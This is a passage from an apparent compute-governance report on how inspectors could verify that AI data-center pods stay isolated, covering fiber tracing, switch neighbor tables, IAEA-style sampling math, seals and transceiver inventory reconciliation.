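Inspectors would start with the labels. The American standard ANSI/TIA-606 sets out a system for naming racks, panels, ports and cables, so that a label identifies both ends of a link. Nvidia's guidelines advise labeling cables at both ends and along the run, and color-coding the cable ties by destination. Good labels make an inspection much faster, but they are part of the operator's declaration.

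Inspectors can easily follow cables within a rack or between neighboring racks. Longer runs go through trays with hundreds of other cables, and patch panels interrupt the visible path. Operators also routinely change the connections at patch panels. *Understanding lifecycle management complexity of datacenter topologies* (2019) summarizes how operators expand a network that is in use: they take the traffic off some links, technicians reconnect the fibers at the patch panels by hand, and the operators test the new links and put traffic back on them. A map of a patch panel is therefore only reliable for the day someone checked it.

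To find the far end of a fiber, a technician unplugs it and an inspector shines a red laser into it with a pen-sized visual fault locator, while a second inspector looks for the light at the other end. This is strong evidence because the inspectors supply the light themselves and it only reaches places the fiber leads to. Light also leaks out at breaks and very tight bends, so the same tool finds damage. The test takes two inspectors and interrupts the link. A 400 Gb/s cable often contains eight working fibers, which may separate at a patch panel, so tracing one does not prove where the other seven go.

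A clip-on fiber identifier can check a fiber without interrupting the link. It bends the fiber slightly so that a little light escapes, and detects whether there is a signal and which way it travels. It works on single fibers that an inspector can get hold of, but poorly on the thick multi-fiber cables common in AI halls. It also cannot find the far end of a fiber unless someone sends a recognizable signal from there.

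Inspectors would measure a fiber's length with an optical time-domain reflectometer. It sends a short pulse of light into one end and records the faint light that the glass scatters back, along with stronger reflections from connectors and breaks. Light travels about 20 centimeters per nanosecond in glass, so each meter of fiber adds about 10 nanoseconds to the round trip. If the reflection from the far end arrives after 600 nanoseconds, the fiber is about 60 meters long.

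Inspectors can compare a fiber's measured length with the floor plan. Nvidia recommends leaving only a little slack at each end of a cable, so a fiber that supposedly runs to the next rack but measures 60 meters goes somewhere else. A matching length does not confirm the destination, because many ports are the same distance away in a hall with rows of identical racks. Reflectometers also have difficulty separating two connectors that are very close together, which is a problem in halls with short cables and several patch panels. They work particularly well on unlit fibers, because no traffic has to stop. This partly makes up for the lack of switch data on those fibers.

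### Fibers that leave the hall

Two pods can also be joined outside the hall, by running an undeclared fiber from each pod through the wall to a switch in the next building. An inspector who traces every cable between racks will miss this connection. Inspectors therefore have to check the hall's boundary and list every cable opening, including empty ducts. They then have to follow the cables at least as far as the meet-me room, where the telephone and internet companies' lines connect to the building's own. A reflectometer can measure a fiber's length beyond the point where inspectors can follow it. If a fiber is declared to end in the meet-me room 80 meters away, but the reflectometer measures two kilometers, the fiber leaves the site.

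Arms control provides a loose precedent for guarding a boundary. At three missile assembly plants, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed 30 monitors outside the other side's fence to check vehicles and objects large enough to hold a banned missile. The rules also prohibited unobstructed underground passages out of the plant. Cabling is harder to control this way because a fiber that can join two pods fits through a hole the width of a pencil, whereas a missile needs a truck or a railway car.

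Other verification proposals depend on the same boundary check. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center, so that inspectors can later test the operator's account of what it computed. The device works only if no wire bypasses it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring of the facility ensures this, and say they do not attempt to solve that problem.

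### What the switches report

Most network equipment can report what it is connected to. Under the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), each device regularly sends a short message with its name and port number down every cable. The device at the other end stores the message and does not pass it on. Each switch uses these messages to build a neighbor table, which lists the device and port at the far end of each working link. An operator can map the network by collecting the tables from all switches. On InfiniBand networks, central management software builds a similar map.

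Engineers use these maps to find mistakes. In the Slim Fly cluster, scripts compared the planned list of connections with the output of InfiniBand's discovery command. The scripts identified wrong, missing and broken cables and gave technicians instructions for fixing them, even during the wiring.

Nvidia's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* describes a commercial tool for the same purpose. The tool compares the actual cabling with the plan through the switches' management interfaces, so it works before the main network does. Its central program can run on any machine connected to the switches' management network. Inspectors could therefore run it on their own computer, but the data would still come from the operator's switches. In large systems, the tool also depends on a small program on every switch.

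Neighbor tables have gaps even when nobody is cheating. *Ethernet Topology Discovery* (2009), a survey, notes that operators cannot easily add LLDP to older equipment. *B.O.D.Y* (2026) describes a system that automatically maps a Brazilian university's surveillance network. The system left 16 ports unclassified, mostly because the servers on them did not send LLDP messages. Its developers expect to fix this by installing a program on the servers, so a server may be missing from the map because it lacks the program.

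For a pod rule, the most important gap is a fiber that runs directly from a server in one pod to a server in another. It bypasses the switches, so no switch's table will list it, whatever software the switches run. The servers' software could list it, but the operator controls that too. Inspectors can reliably find such a fiber only by looking at the servers' ports.

The methods compare as follows.

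| Method | What it shows | Interrupts the link? | Who controls the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting by eye | Number and position of ports, modules and cables | No | Inspectors |
| Labels and drawings | Where the operator says cables go | No | Operator |
| Red laser | Which two ends belong to the same fiber | Yes | Inspectors |
| Clip-on identifier | Whether a fiber carries a signal, and in which direction | Usually not | Inspectors |
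| Reflectometer | Length, connectors and breaks | Usually, unless the fiber is unlit | Inspectors |
| Transceiver data read by a switch | Maker, serial number, type, light levels | No | Operator |
| Transceiver data read by a handheld reader | Maker, serial number, type | Yes | Inspectors, but the stored data may be altered |
| Neighbor tables | Device and port at the far end of a working link | No | Operator |

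### Comparing the two maps

Tracing a fiber shows where it goes, even if it is unused, but inspectors can trace only one cable at a time. Neighbor tables cover every switch in the hall at once, but they list only the links working at that moment. Inspectors can compare the two to find where to look more closely.

If inspectors trace a cable to a switch port with no entry in the LLDP neighbor table, the cable may be an unlit spare, the operator may have turned off the port in software, or the device at the far end may not send LLDP messages. Inspectors can find out which by having the operator turn on the port, or by plugging a laptop into the cable and waiting for a message. If the table lists a different neighbor from the one they reached by tracing the cable, either they lost track of the fiber at a patch panel or the table is wrong.

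A simple test combines both methods. An inspector picks a cable, and a technician unplugs it at the switch. A second inspector stands at the server where the cable should end and checks that the light on the right port goes out, while a third checks that the right entry disappears from the neighbor table. The declared connection must match both results. An operator showing inspectors a prepared table would have to make it change correctly for a cable the operator didn't choose. Each test briefly cuts one accelerator's fast link, which can disrupt the model that its pod is serving.

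Software can also compare the complete map with the plan. *A3* (2020) describes a system that finds wiring mistakes in fat trees, whose regular structure makes a misplaced cable stand out. According to the paper, the system can locate the faults if they number fewer than half the ports on a switch, or up to 63 with 128-port switches. Isolated pods are easier to check, since the correct map consists of 16 separate groups and any link between two groups is wrong. But these programs are designed to find accidental errors in truthful data, and they cannot detect a link that the switches do not report.

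### Trials, error rates and times

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind of inspection under an AI agreement, real or simulated. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes some of the closest work. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that copies network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators and recomputes results to check what they ran. Lucid Computing operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. The descriptions do not mention cable tracing at either site. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia plans physical inspections of equipment after delivery, but these are meant to confirm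 that it is still at an authorized location.

Physical inspection in general is well established. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research center in Uppsala, reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centers as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. That rating covers inspections of any kind, so it gives little indication of whether a team can find one wrong cable among thousands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial data-center audits as a late phase in building an international AI agency, and notes that the IAEA did not agree on its model for inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

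There don't seem to be any measured error rates for tracing cables either. *A3* calls miswired cables and similar faults nearly inevitable when building a data center. *Jellyfish* (2011), a proposal for randomly wired networks, expects some human errors in cabling but considers them easy to detect with LLDP. Neither paper gives a rate, and Mogul and Wilkes (2023), writing at Google, still list as a research question whether people can handle network parts without errors or excessive work. Even an honest operator's halls will contain some wrong cables, and without a known error rate, inspectors cannot say how many are too many.

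Published times are missing too, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. If two inspectors needed five minutes per cable to find both ends, test it and have a technician clean and reconnect it, the 2,048 fast links in the example hall would take them about 170 hours, or 21 eight-hour days. The storage, front-end and management cables would take more time.

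## How would inspectors sample a hall too large to check in full?

At the assumed five minutes per cable, two inspectors would need about 21 working days to trace the 2,048 fast links in the example hall, and the largest clusters are many times bigger. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. *Statistics applied to safeguards* notes that practical constraints usually limit them to part of an inventory, so they draw conclusions about the rest from a sample. ("Safeguards" is the nuclear term for the accounting and inspections that check whether countries divert material to weapons.)

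The sample size depends mostly on how many illicit links a violation requires. If an operator needs dozens of them to train across pods, a small random sample will probably include one, but if a single link is enough, inspectors have to check nearly every link.

### How many illicit links does training need?

The IAEA plans its samples around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a sampling plan aims to detect, with a required probability, the diversion of one significant quantity from a stratum (a group of similar items). For an interconnect limit, the equivalent is the smallest number of illicit links that would let pods train together.

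Ordinary training needs 131 GB/s per pod, which takes at least three 400 Gb/s links. The 16 pods of the example hall therefore need at least 48 links, and up to 96 with common ways of pooling gradients.

For example, the operator could secretly connect three of the existing fast ports in each pod to a hidden switch instead of the pod's own. This would misdirect 48 of the 2,048 ports, or 2.3 percent. The accelerators that lose their ports could still send data through their neighbors in the same server.

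An operator willing to accept training steps at least two and a half times as long could use one port per pod. With faster 800 Gb/s ports, two per pod would be enough, so inspectors would have only 32 wrong ports to find. Training methods that exchange less data would need even fewer ports.

### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose a hall has *N* ports, *r* of them illicit, and inspectors trace *n* ports chosen at random without replacement, meaning they never trace the same port twice.

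Consider the illicit ports one at a time. The chance that the sample misses the first is (*N* − *n*)/*N*, the share of ports that inspectors leave untraced. If it does, *N* − 1 other ports remain, of which *N* − *n* − 1 are untraced, so the chance of missing the second as well is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying *r* such fractions gives the chance of missing them all, and the detection probability *P* is one minus that:

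P = 1 − (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − r + 1)/(N − r + 1)

If inspectors check a random sample of the hall's equipment, the hypergeometric distribution gives their chance of finding at least one discrepancy. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) illustrates it with a vendor who has ten customers, three of them dissatisfied, and asks five at random. The chance of missing all three is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in twelve, so the vendor has about a 92 percent chance of hearing at least one complaint.

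Inspectors usually use a simpler version. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and Thomas Krieger present it in their chapter of Abbas and Peerani's *Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (2023), a textbook for a European course on safeguards. When *r* is much smaller than *N*, all the fractions are close to 1 − *n*/*N*, so:

- detection probability: *P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*
- sample size for a chosen *P*: *n* ≈ *N* × [1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*r*)]

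To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 48 illicit ports among 2,048, inspectors would sample 2,048 × (1 − 0.05^(1/48)), or 124 ports. The exact formula gives 123. The approximation gives a slightly larger sample because it replaces each fraction in the exact formula with a slightly larger one.

Another common shortcut treats each draw as if inspectors could pick the same port again. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) advises using it only when the population is at least ten times the sample. For 48 illicit ports, the shortcut gives 127 checks, which is close to the correct number. For a single illicit port, it gives more than 6,100, three times the number of ports in the hall. The correct number is 1,946, because the sample has to cover 95 percent of the ports to have a 95 percent chance of including one particular port.

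At five minutes per port, the sample sizes for 95 percent detection are as follows.

| Violation | Illicit ports | Ports to trace | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall rewired into two groups of 1,024 | at least 1,792 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Six 400 Gb/s ports per pod | 96 | 62 | 5 hours |
| Three 400 Gb/s ports per pod | 48 | 123 | 10 hours |
| Two 800 Gb/s ports per pod | 32 | 182 | 15 hours |
| One port per pod | 16 | 349 | 29 hours |
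| One cable between two pods | 2 | 1,590 | 133 hours |
| One port with a cable out of the hall | 1 | 1,946 | 162 hours |

The top row covers the rail-only wiring, which inspectors cannot detect by counting equipment. At most one of the eight cables from each server leads to the declared switch, so inspectors would almost certainly detect this wiring by tracing two random cables.

These probabilities assume that the hall is in violation. The chance that a hall is clean if it passes also depends on how likely cheating was before the inspection, so it is not necessarily 95 percent. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which works out sampling for a search for nuclear warheads in space, calculates the two probabilities separately.

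### Checks that can miss

The arithmetic so far assumes that an inspector who traces an illicit port always recognizes it. Safeguards specialists call this kind of check attribute sampling, in which each item is either defective or not and is always classified correctly. This assumption is reasonable for counting sealed containers but less so for cables, because an inspector can lose track of a fiber at a crowded patch panel.

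Inspectors may miss a violation even in an item they check. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* accounts for this by multiplying the share of items checked by the chance of recognizing a violation in a checked item. To a good approximation, only the product matters. If inspectors recognize four out of five illicit ports they trace, they have to trace about 155 ports instead of 123 to have the same chance of finding at least one of the 48 illicit ports, which adds less than three hours.

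When a hall has only one illicit port, a larger sample cannot make up for inspectors failing to recognize it. If they recognize an illicit port 80 percent of the time, they have an 80 percent chance of finding it even if they trace every port in the hall.

### Sampling whole pods

Inspectors could instead choose a few pods at random and trace everything in them. Tracing the 128 fast ports in one pod takes nearly 11 hours.

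The same formula applies, with pods in place of ports. If eight of the 16 pods have illicit links and inspectors choose four, the chance of missing all eight is 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 × 5/13, or 3.8 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 96 percent chance of detection, for 43 hours of work. That chance falls to 88 percent if six pods have illicit links, 73 percent if four do, and 45 percent if two do.

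Whether to sample ports or pods depends on how many illicit links each pod has.

| Linked pods | Illicit ports in each | Random ports for 95% | Time | Whole pods for 95% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 123 | 10 hours | 1 | 11 hours |
| 8 | 3 | 239 | 20 hours | 4 | 43 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 452 | 38 hours | 8 | 85 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 804 | 67 hours | 12 | 128 hours |
| 16 | 1 | 349 | 29 hours | 1 | 11 hours |
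| 8 | 1 | 639 | 53 hours | 4 | 43 hours |
| 4 | 1 | 1,079 | 90 hours | 8 | 85 hours |
| 2 | 1 | 1,590 | 133 hours | 12 | 128 hours |

Checking random ports is better in every case with three illicit ports per pod, because the violation is spread over many ports and finding any one of them reveals it. If there is only one illicit port per pod, inspectors do better by checking whole pods. They don't know which kind of violation they are looking for, so a sensible plan would use both methods.

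Sampling whole pods has two practical advantages not shown in the table. Inspectors can check a pod's storage, front-end and management cables while its cabinets are open. They also disturb only a few pods, so the operator can move users' requests to other pods in advance.

### What inspectors should count in full

A random sample can only test items on the list it is drawn from. If the operator adds a network card to a server or hides a switch and leaves it out of the declaration, a random draw from the declared ports will never select it. So inspectors have to make their own complete list of the hall's switches, servers and ports before they sample.

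Some of these items are few enough to check completely. The example hall should have 16 fast switches and 16 declared pod exits, each with a throttling device. Inspectors should also look for undeclared exits by checking every server for extra cards and each pod's boundary for cables that cross it. With four servers per rack, the hall has 64 racks of servers. If a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to count and photograph the cards and cables in a rack, four pairs could finish in 80 minutes.

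This count could also expose a careless version of the 48-port violation. If the operator diverts three ports in each pod, three sockets on that pod's switch are left empty, even though every socket is declared as in use. A more careful operator would fill them with modules and cables that lead nowhere, and inspectors would have to trace cables to detect this.

### Dividing the sample between fast and slow ports

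Inspectors then have to decide how to divide their time between different kinds of port. Under the IAEA's rule, as Avenhaus and colleagues explain it, inspectors calculate the sample size for each class of item as if the entire violation took place in that class. This rule works well for cables.

Suppose each server in the example hall also has two 200 Gb/s ports for storage and front-end traffic, 512 in total. Training over these ports alone would use six per pod, or 96 across the hall. By the formula, inspectors need to trace 16 of the 512 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 96. Adding the 124 fast ports already calculated brings the total to 140, which inspectors can trace in less than 12 hours.

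The operator gains nothing by splitting the violation between the classes. If 30 percent of the illicit capacity runs over the slower ports, the chance of escaping detection is 0.05^0.3 on those ports and 0.05^0.7 on the fast ones. The chance of escaping on both is the product, 0.05, which is the same for any other split.

The rule also requires less sampling of slower ports, because an operator would need more of them to carry the same traffic. For example, a pod's 16 management ports run at about 1 Gb/s each and together carry 2 GB/s, about a sixty-fifth of what ordinary training needs. Inspectors therefore need not sample them to detect ordinary training, though the ports would still matter under a strict cap of 1 Mb/s per pod.

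Avenhaus and colleagues analyze inspection as a game in which the operator chooses the violation that is hardest to find and the inspector chooses the best response. They show that the IAEA's rule is, to a good approximation, the best strategy when each check takes the same effort and the inspector announces the plan in advance. Inspectors could therefore publish how many ports of each kind they will trace, as long as they keep secret which ports they choose.

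The chapter also describes combining two methods, as inspectors have done for years with fresh reactor fuel. They take quick, rough measurements of many items to find large discrepancies, and slow, accurate measurements of a few items to find small ones. In a data center, the quick method could be comparing a port's label and neighbor-table entry with the declaration. The slow method would be tracing the cable with a red laser, in case the operator has falsified the labels and software.

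*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) considers another refinement, checking suspicious items more often. Inspectors might favor racks next to an outside wall, for example. The paper's model assumes that the inspectors' suspicions are accurate, but an operator who guesses them can put the illicit links where inspectors rarely look, so most of the sample should stay purely random.

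### Drawing the sample

Inspectors should generate the random numbers themselves, since an operator who can predict them knows which ports to leave alone. The operator may worry that inspectors will only pretend to choose at random and will pick the racks they want to spy on, so both sides can watch the draw. The example hall has 2,048 ports, which is two to the eleventh power, so eleven coin tosses select any port with equal probability. To draw more than a hundred ports, dice or a simple machine that both sides have examined would be quicker.

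The operator should submit the full declaration before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, the operator could correct the entries for the chosen ports and leave the rest false. Inspectors should also announce each port just before they trace it, so that technicians cannot move cables ahead of them.

An operator may say that some of the chosen racks are unavailable because they are under repair or serve an important customer. If inspectors accept this and draw replacements, the sample is no longer random. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* lists restricting access and not following agreed sampling methods as possible anomalies, which are findings that can prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about a country. An AI agreement could treat such cases similarly and have inspectors seal an unavailable rack at once and trace it later.

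### Keeping the hall still

The formulas assume that the illicit ports stay where they are during the inspection, but an operator could move them. While inspectors spend 11 hours on one pod, technicians can reconnect the illicit cables in another, then change them back when the inspectors move on. The operator can also move switches. If inspectors count the switches in one room on Monday and in the next on Tuesday, the operator can show them the same switch twice to hide a missing one, or keep an undeclared switch in whichever room they are not visiting.

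Inspectors should therefore count switches, cards and exits at the same time across the hall, with no changes allowed until the counts are finished. The IAEA similarly schedules its main yearly check of a nuclear facility, the physical inventory verification, to coincide with the operator's own stocktaking or follow it closely.

Tracing takes too long to do all at once, so inspectors need seals. They could seal all the racks at the start and open them one by one, or seal each pod as soon as they have chosen it. Seals also save work on later visits because, as Avenhaus and colleagues put it, verifying sealed items means checking the seals. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of a reactor that runs for more than a year between refuelings. If the core has been under seal since the last verification, inspectors do not recheck the fuel until the operator next opens it. NEI Magazine likewise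 describes seals and cameras as a way to reduce how often inspectors repeat the accounting.

In the example hall, a seal on each rack would replace 2,048 port checks with 64 seal checks, few enough to do every time. But technicians have to open racks to replace failed hardware, and inspectors would need almost three hours to retrace the 32 fast ports in each opened rack.

Short notice matters for the same reason. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but they can give two hours or less for places on a site they are already visiting. A technician who needs a minute per cable could reroute all 48 illicit links in under an hour, so even two hours is too long without seals or cameras.

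The IAEA also makes surprise visits more useful by having some operators regularly send records of their activity, daily in the glossary's example, to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors who arrive unannounced can then compare the facility with a declaration the operator made before knowing about the visit. A data center could record every cable change this way.

### What repeated visits add

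Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. If inspections were monthly, an operator doing a training run that long would have to keep the illicit links hidden, or remove and restore them, at least twice.

If inspectors draw a new random sample at each visit and the illicit links stay in place, the chance that the links escape detection is the product of the chances at each visit. With 48 illicit ports, three visits of 41 ports each give a 94.7 percent chance of detection, almost the same as one visit of 123. Inspectors can therefore make three surprise visits instead of one without checking more ports in total.

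Repeated sampling is much less effective against a single illicit port. A sample of 205 ports has a 10 percent chance of including it, so inspectors would need 29 visits, each with a new sample of that size, for a 95 percent chance of finding it. They would trace almost 6,000 ports in total, many of them more than once. If they sealed each port after tracing it, they could choose new ones on every visit and cover the whole hall in ten visits.

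### Is catching one violation enough?

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that random sampling takes little effort because it only has to catch one instance of cheating. The argument concerns a "covert adversary", a state that wants to break the rules but cannot risk being caught. Such a state will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, is greater than its expected gain.

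Inspectors may not need a 95 percent chance of detection. If a state believes it would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating, any chance above 10 percent should be enough to deter it. Tracing 205 ports, which takes about 17 hours, gives that chance even if only one port is illicit. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including whistleblower programs and national intelligence. If one of these and the cable inspection each had a 50 percent chance of finding a violation, together they would have a 75 percent chance. But a state that expects a secretly trained model to give it a decisive military advantage may risk almost any penalty.

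Cankaya also calculates that inspectors who check 300 items have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation that affects 1 percent of them, however many items there are. The number of checks stays the same only if the number of illicit items grows in proportion to the total. If a hall had 160 pods instead of 16, and every pod had three illicit ports, inspectors would still need only about 125 checks. But if only 16 of the 160 pods had illicit ports, there would be 48 among 20,480, and inspectors would have to trace about 1,240 ports, which would take more than 100 hours. An operator can therefore hide a training run of a given size more easily in a larger hall.

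In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, a commenter objected that the argument fails if the inspection produces many false alarms. The proposed system would use AI agents to judge whether records show a forbidden use, and the commenter expected these agents to flag so much innocent activity that a cheating state could persuade inspectors to ignore the flags. Another participant added that a cheater would not need to avoid the sample if its violations looked like the usual errors. The draft acknowledges that inspectors cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating or a malfunction caused it, and calls for tests to identify typical false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating them.

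Honest mistakes can also show up in a sample of cables. Suppose 20 of the example hall's 2,048 ports, about 1 percent, are accidentally wired differently from the declaration. A random sample of 123 ports would include at least one of them 71 percent of the time, so inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse most honest operators with that error rate.

Innocent mistakes are less of a problem when checking cables than when checking AI judgments about content, because inspectors can see what kind of error they have found. If a technician plugs a cable into the wrong socket on the right switch, the pod is still isolated, but a cable that leads to another pod breaks the isolation rule whatever the reason. Inspectors can leave that cable in place, trace the rest of both pods and see what the link connects to. A technician's mistake might explain one such cable, but not 48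 that run to the same undeclared switch.

Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the IAEA compares each selected item with its declared value, and a difference above a set threshold raises an alarm and prompts an investigation of the cause. In *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*, Stewart and Schneider also treat statistical evidence as a reason to investigate, and rely on the investigation for evidence of diversion or concealment.

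Inspectors could also allow for mistakes by raising an alarm only after finding two cables between pods. With 48 illicit ports, this lowers the detection probability of a 123-port sample from 95 to 80 percent. Tracing 193 ports instead would restore it to 95 percent and take about six hours longer. The allowance adds little work because the violation involves many ports.

Random sampling does not work for a single cable between two pods, which is the violation a sample is least likely to find and an operator can most easily explain as a mistake. An agreement could therefore require operators to search for stray cables and report them before each visit. Any unreported cable between pods would then count as a violation, even if it was an accident.

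## What could vendors' shipment records add to the count?

Vendors' shipment records can help inspectors notice equipment that the operator left out of its declaration, which a random sample of declared items would miss. If vendors report what they shipped to a hall, inspectors can work out how much equipment should be there and compare that with what they find. Accountants call this inventory reconciliation, and the IAEA uses a version of it to check whether nuclear material has gone missing.

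Checking the count against vendors' shipment records works best for expensive items with few makers, such as accelerators. It works less well for the parts of an illicit link between pods, which are small, fairly cheap and sold by many companies.

### Nuclear material accounting

A nuclear operator divides a plant into material balance areas and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. About once a year, the operator also measures everything inside. For each area, the IAEA then looks at:

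- difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount expected from the books, and the last is the amount the operator measured. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is positive when material is missing and negative when there is more than expected.

When one plant ships material to another, both report the amount and the agency compares the two reports. Under the same system, a data center that wanted to understate a delivery would need its vendor to report the same false figure.

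Plants that handle powders or liquids can't measure them exactly, so some difference between recorded and measured amounts is normal. Inspectors estimate how large a difference measurement error could plausibly cause and investigate anything larger. For example, a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 percent for such plants, or 80 kg in this case. A significant quantity of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, is 8 kg, so enough for about ten bombs could go missing without exceeding the expected error.

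The glossary sets a stricter standard for plants that hold only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. There the difference should be zero, and any other result is a reason to investigate. In principle, the same standard should apply to transceivers, which are also countable, but technicians throw away failed transceivers, which doesn't happen with fuel assemblies.

### One year in the example hall

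Suppose the isolated-pod version of the example hall starts the year with no spares and 4,096 transceivers, one at each end of its 2,048 fast links. A year later, the accounts look like this.

| Entry | Transceivers | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,096 | Inspectors, from their last count |
| Delivered | + 600 | Vendor |
| Declared failed and scrapped | − 250 | Operator only |
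| Returned to the vendor | − 100 | Vendor |
| Expected stock | 4,346 | |
| Counted | 4,301 | Inspectors |
| Unexplained | 45 missing | |

The 45 missing modules are only about 1 percent of the expected stock, but they are nearly a fifth of the expected spares. All 4,096 sockets in the hall are still full, so the whole shortage is in the storeroom, where inspectors found 205 spares instead of 250.

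Ordinary training would need 48 diverted ports, which would leave 48 modules idle in the pods' own switches. If the operator keeps those modules in place as a disguise, the hidden switch at the other end needs another 48 modules, or 24 if each has two ports. A 1 percent discrepancy is therefore roughly the size of the violation.

Ordinary carelessness could also produce a gap of roughly this size. If technicians removed 395 modules during the year and forgot to record 45 of them, about one in nine, the records would show 350 removals and 45 modules would be unaccounted for. Inspectors could not tell from the totals alone which of the two explanations was right.

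An agreement should set its tolerance as a number of modules instead of a percentage. In a hall with 160 pods and 40,960 transceivers, a 1 percent tolerance would allow about 410 to go missing, more than eight times what an operator needs to join 16 of the pods. Inspectors would also have to add up the discrepancies across years, since an operator who lost 45 modules every year would be missing 135 after three.

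### Matching serial numbers

Inspectors could learn more by comparing serial numbers instead of totals. In the example, they would have the serial numbers of the 45 missing modules and could search for them at other sites. If one later turned up in another hall, inspectors would know the first hall's records were wrong and could ask how the module got there.

Serial numbers also reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Suppose 93 modules are missing from the hall and it contains 48 others that no vendor reported. The total is still 4,301 and the difference is still 45, but there are 141 discrepancies to explain.

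Even a perfect match of serial numbers would not rule out the violation. An operator could move the 48 idle modules from the pods' switches to the hidden switch instead of buying new ones. The module count would still match the shipment records, although inspectors could find the 48 empty sockets by examining the pods' switches. The operator could also use copper cables, which need no optical modules, for some links.

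### How many transceivers should fail?

The 250 modules declared failed are the weakest entry in the accounts. The vendor can confirm deliveries and returns, but only the operator knows how many modules technicians scrapped. If 200 failed and the operator reported 250, it could use the other 50 elsewhere and the accounts would still balance.

Inspectors could ask whether 250 failures is plausible. Manufacturers commonly quote a mean time between failures of a million hours or more for a transceiver. At a million hours, 4,096 modules running all year would have about 36 failures. Nvidia's advice on spare cables, which comes to about 20 for this hall, also suggests a low failure rate. By those standards, 250 failures, or 6 percent of the modules in use, is suspiciously many.

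But manufacturers calculate these lifetimes for good conditions, and modules in AI halls run hot and under constant load. A pessimistic assumption of a five-year average lifetime gives about 820 failures a year. Because estimates range from a few dozen to several hundred, an operator could overstate failures by 50 without looking unusual. Inspectors would need failure records from many similar halls to narrow the range, but operators rarely publish them.

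Technicians also replace modules that still work. When a link has errors, swapping the module is often the quickest thing to try, even though the cause may be a dirty connector. Some of the 250 "failed" modules could therefore still carry data after a cleaning.

The simplest remedy is for operators to keep every failed module until the next inspection. Inspectors could then count the modules, read their serial numbers and watch a technician crush them, so the operator would no longer be the only source for the number. Storing the 250 modules would cost very little because they would fit in a few boxes.

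### Shortages and surpluses

If inspectors count less equipment than the vendors delivered, the rest is somewhere they have not looked. It may be in the rubbish, in another of the operator's halls or in a hidden switch above the ceiling. Inspectors can search the building again, check the operator's other sites and trace more ports.

A surplus raises doubts about the records. If inspectors had counted 4,391 transceivers instead of 4,301, the operator would have 45 more than the vendors' records account for. Somebody may have miscounted the opening stock or forgotten to report a delivery. But the operator may have a supplier that does not report to inspectors, in which case inspectors cannot rely on the records for the operator's other halls either.

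However, inspectors would see a surplus only if the operator were careless. If an operator bought 48 modules from an unreported supplier and hid them, the modules would be missing from both the records and the count, and the accounts would balance. The reliability of a balanced account therefore depends on how thoroughly inspectors search the building and how much of the market the reporting vendors cover.

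A recent smuggling case involved a shortage in Malaysia and a surplus in Shanghai. Bloomberg reported in late November that a Shanghai data center had a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said it had traced the numbers to its shipments to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

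Inspectors should have found 72 accelerators missing in Malaysia and 72 too many in Shanghai. Proposals that treat a rack as a pod would count that as a whole pod. Gigabyte's records were good enough to establish where the system came from, but only after journalists had found the serial numbers in Shanghai.

### Which equipment can inspectors trace?

Accelerators are the easiest to trace. A few companies design nearly all of them, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and recent models contain a cryptographic key for authenticating the chip. Inspectors start with good records, though they can still lose track of accelerators, as the Shanghai case suggests.

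Switches are nearly as good to track, and for a pod rule they may be the most useful item. Joining the 16 pods takes dozens of modules but only one extra switch, and a seventeenth switch is hard to dismiss as a counting error. Switches have serial numbers on the case and in software, and their makers often keep service contracts that record who owns them.

The hidden switch does not have to be new. Connecting 48 links at 400 Gb/s takes a total capacity of 19.2 Tb/s, and manufacturers have sold single switches with that capacity for about five years. Inspectors would need sales and resale records that go back at least that far. An older pair of smaller switches would also work.

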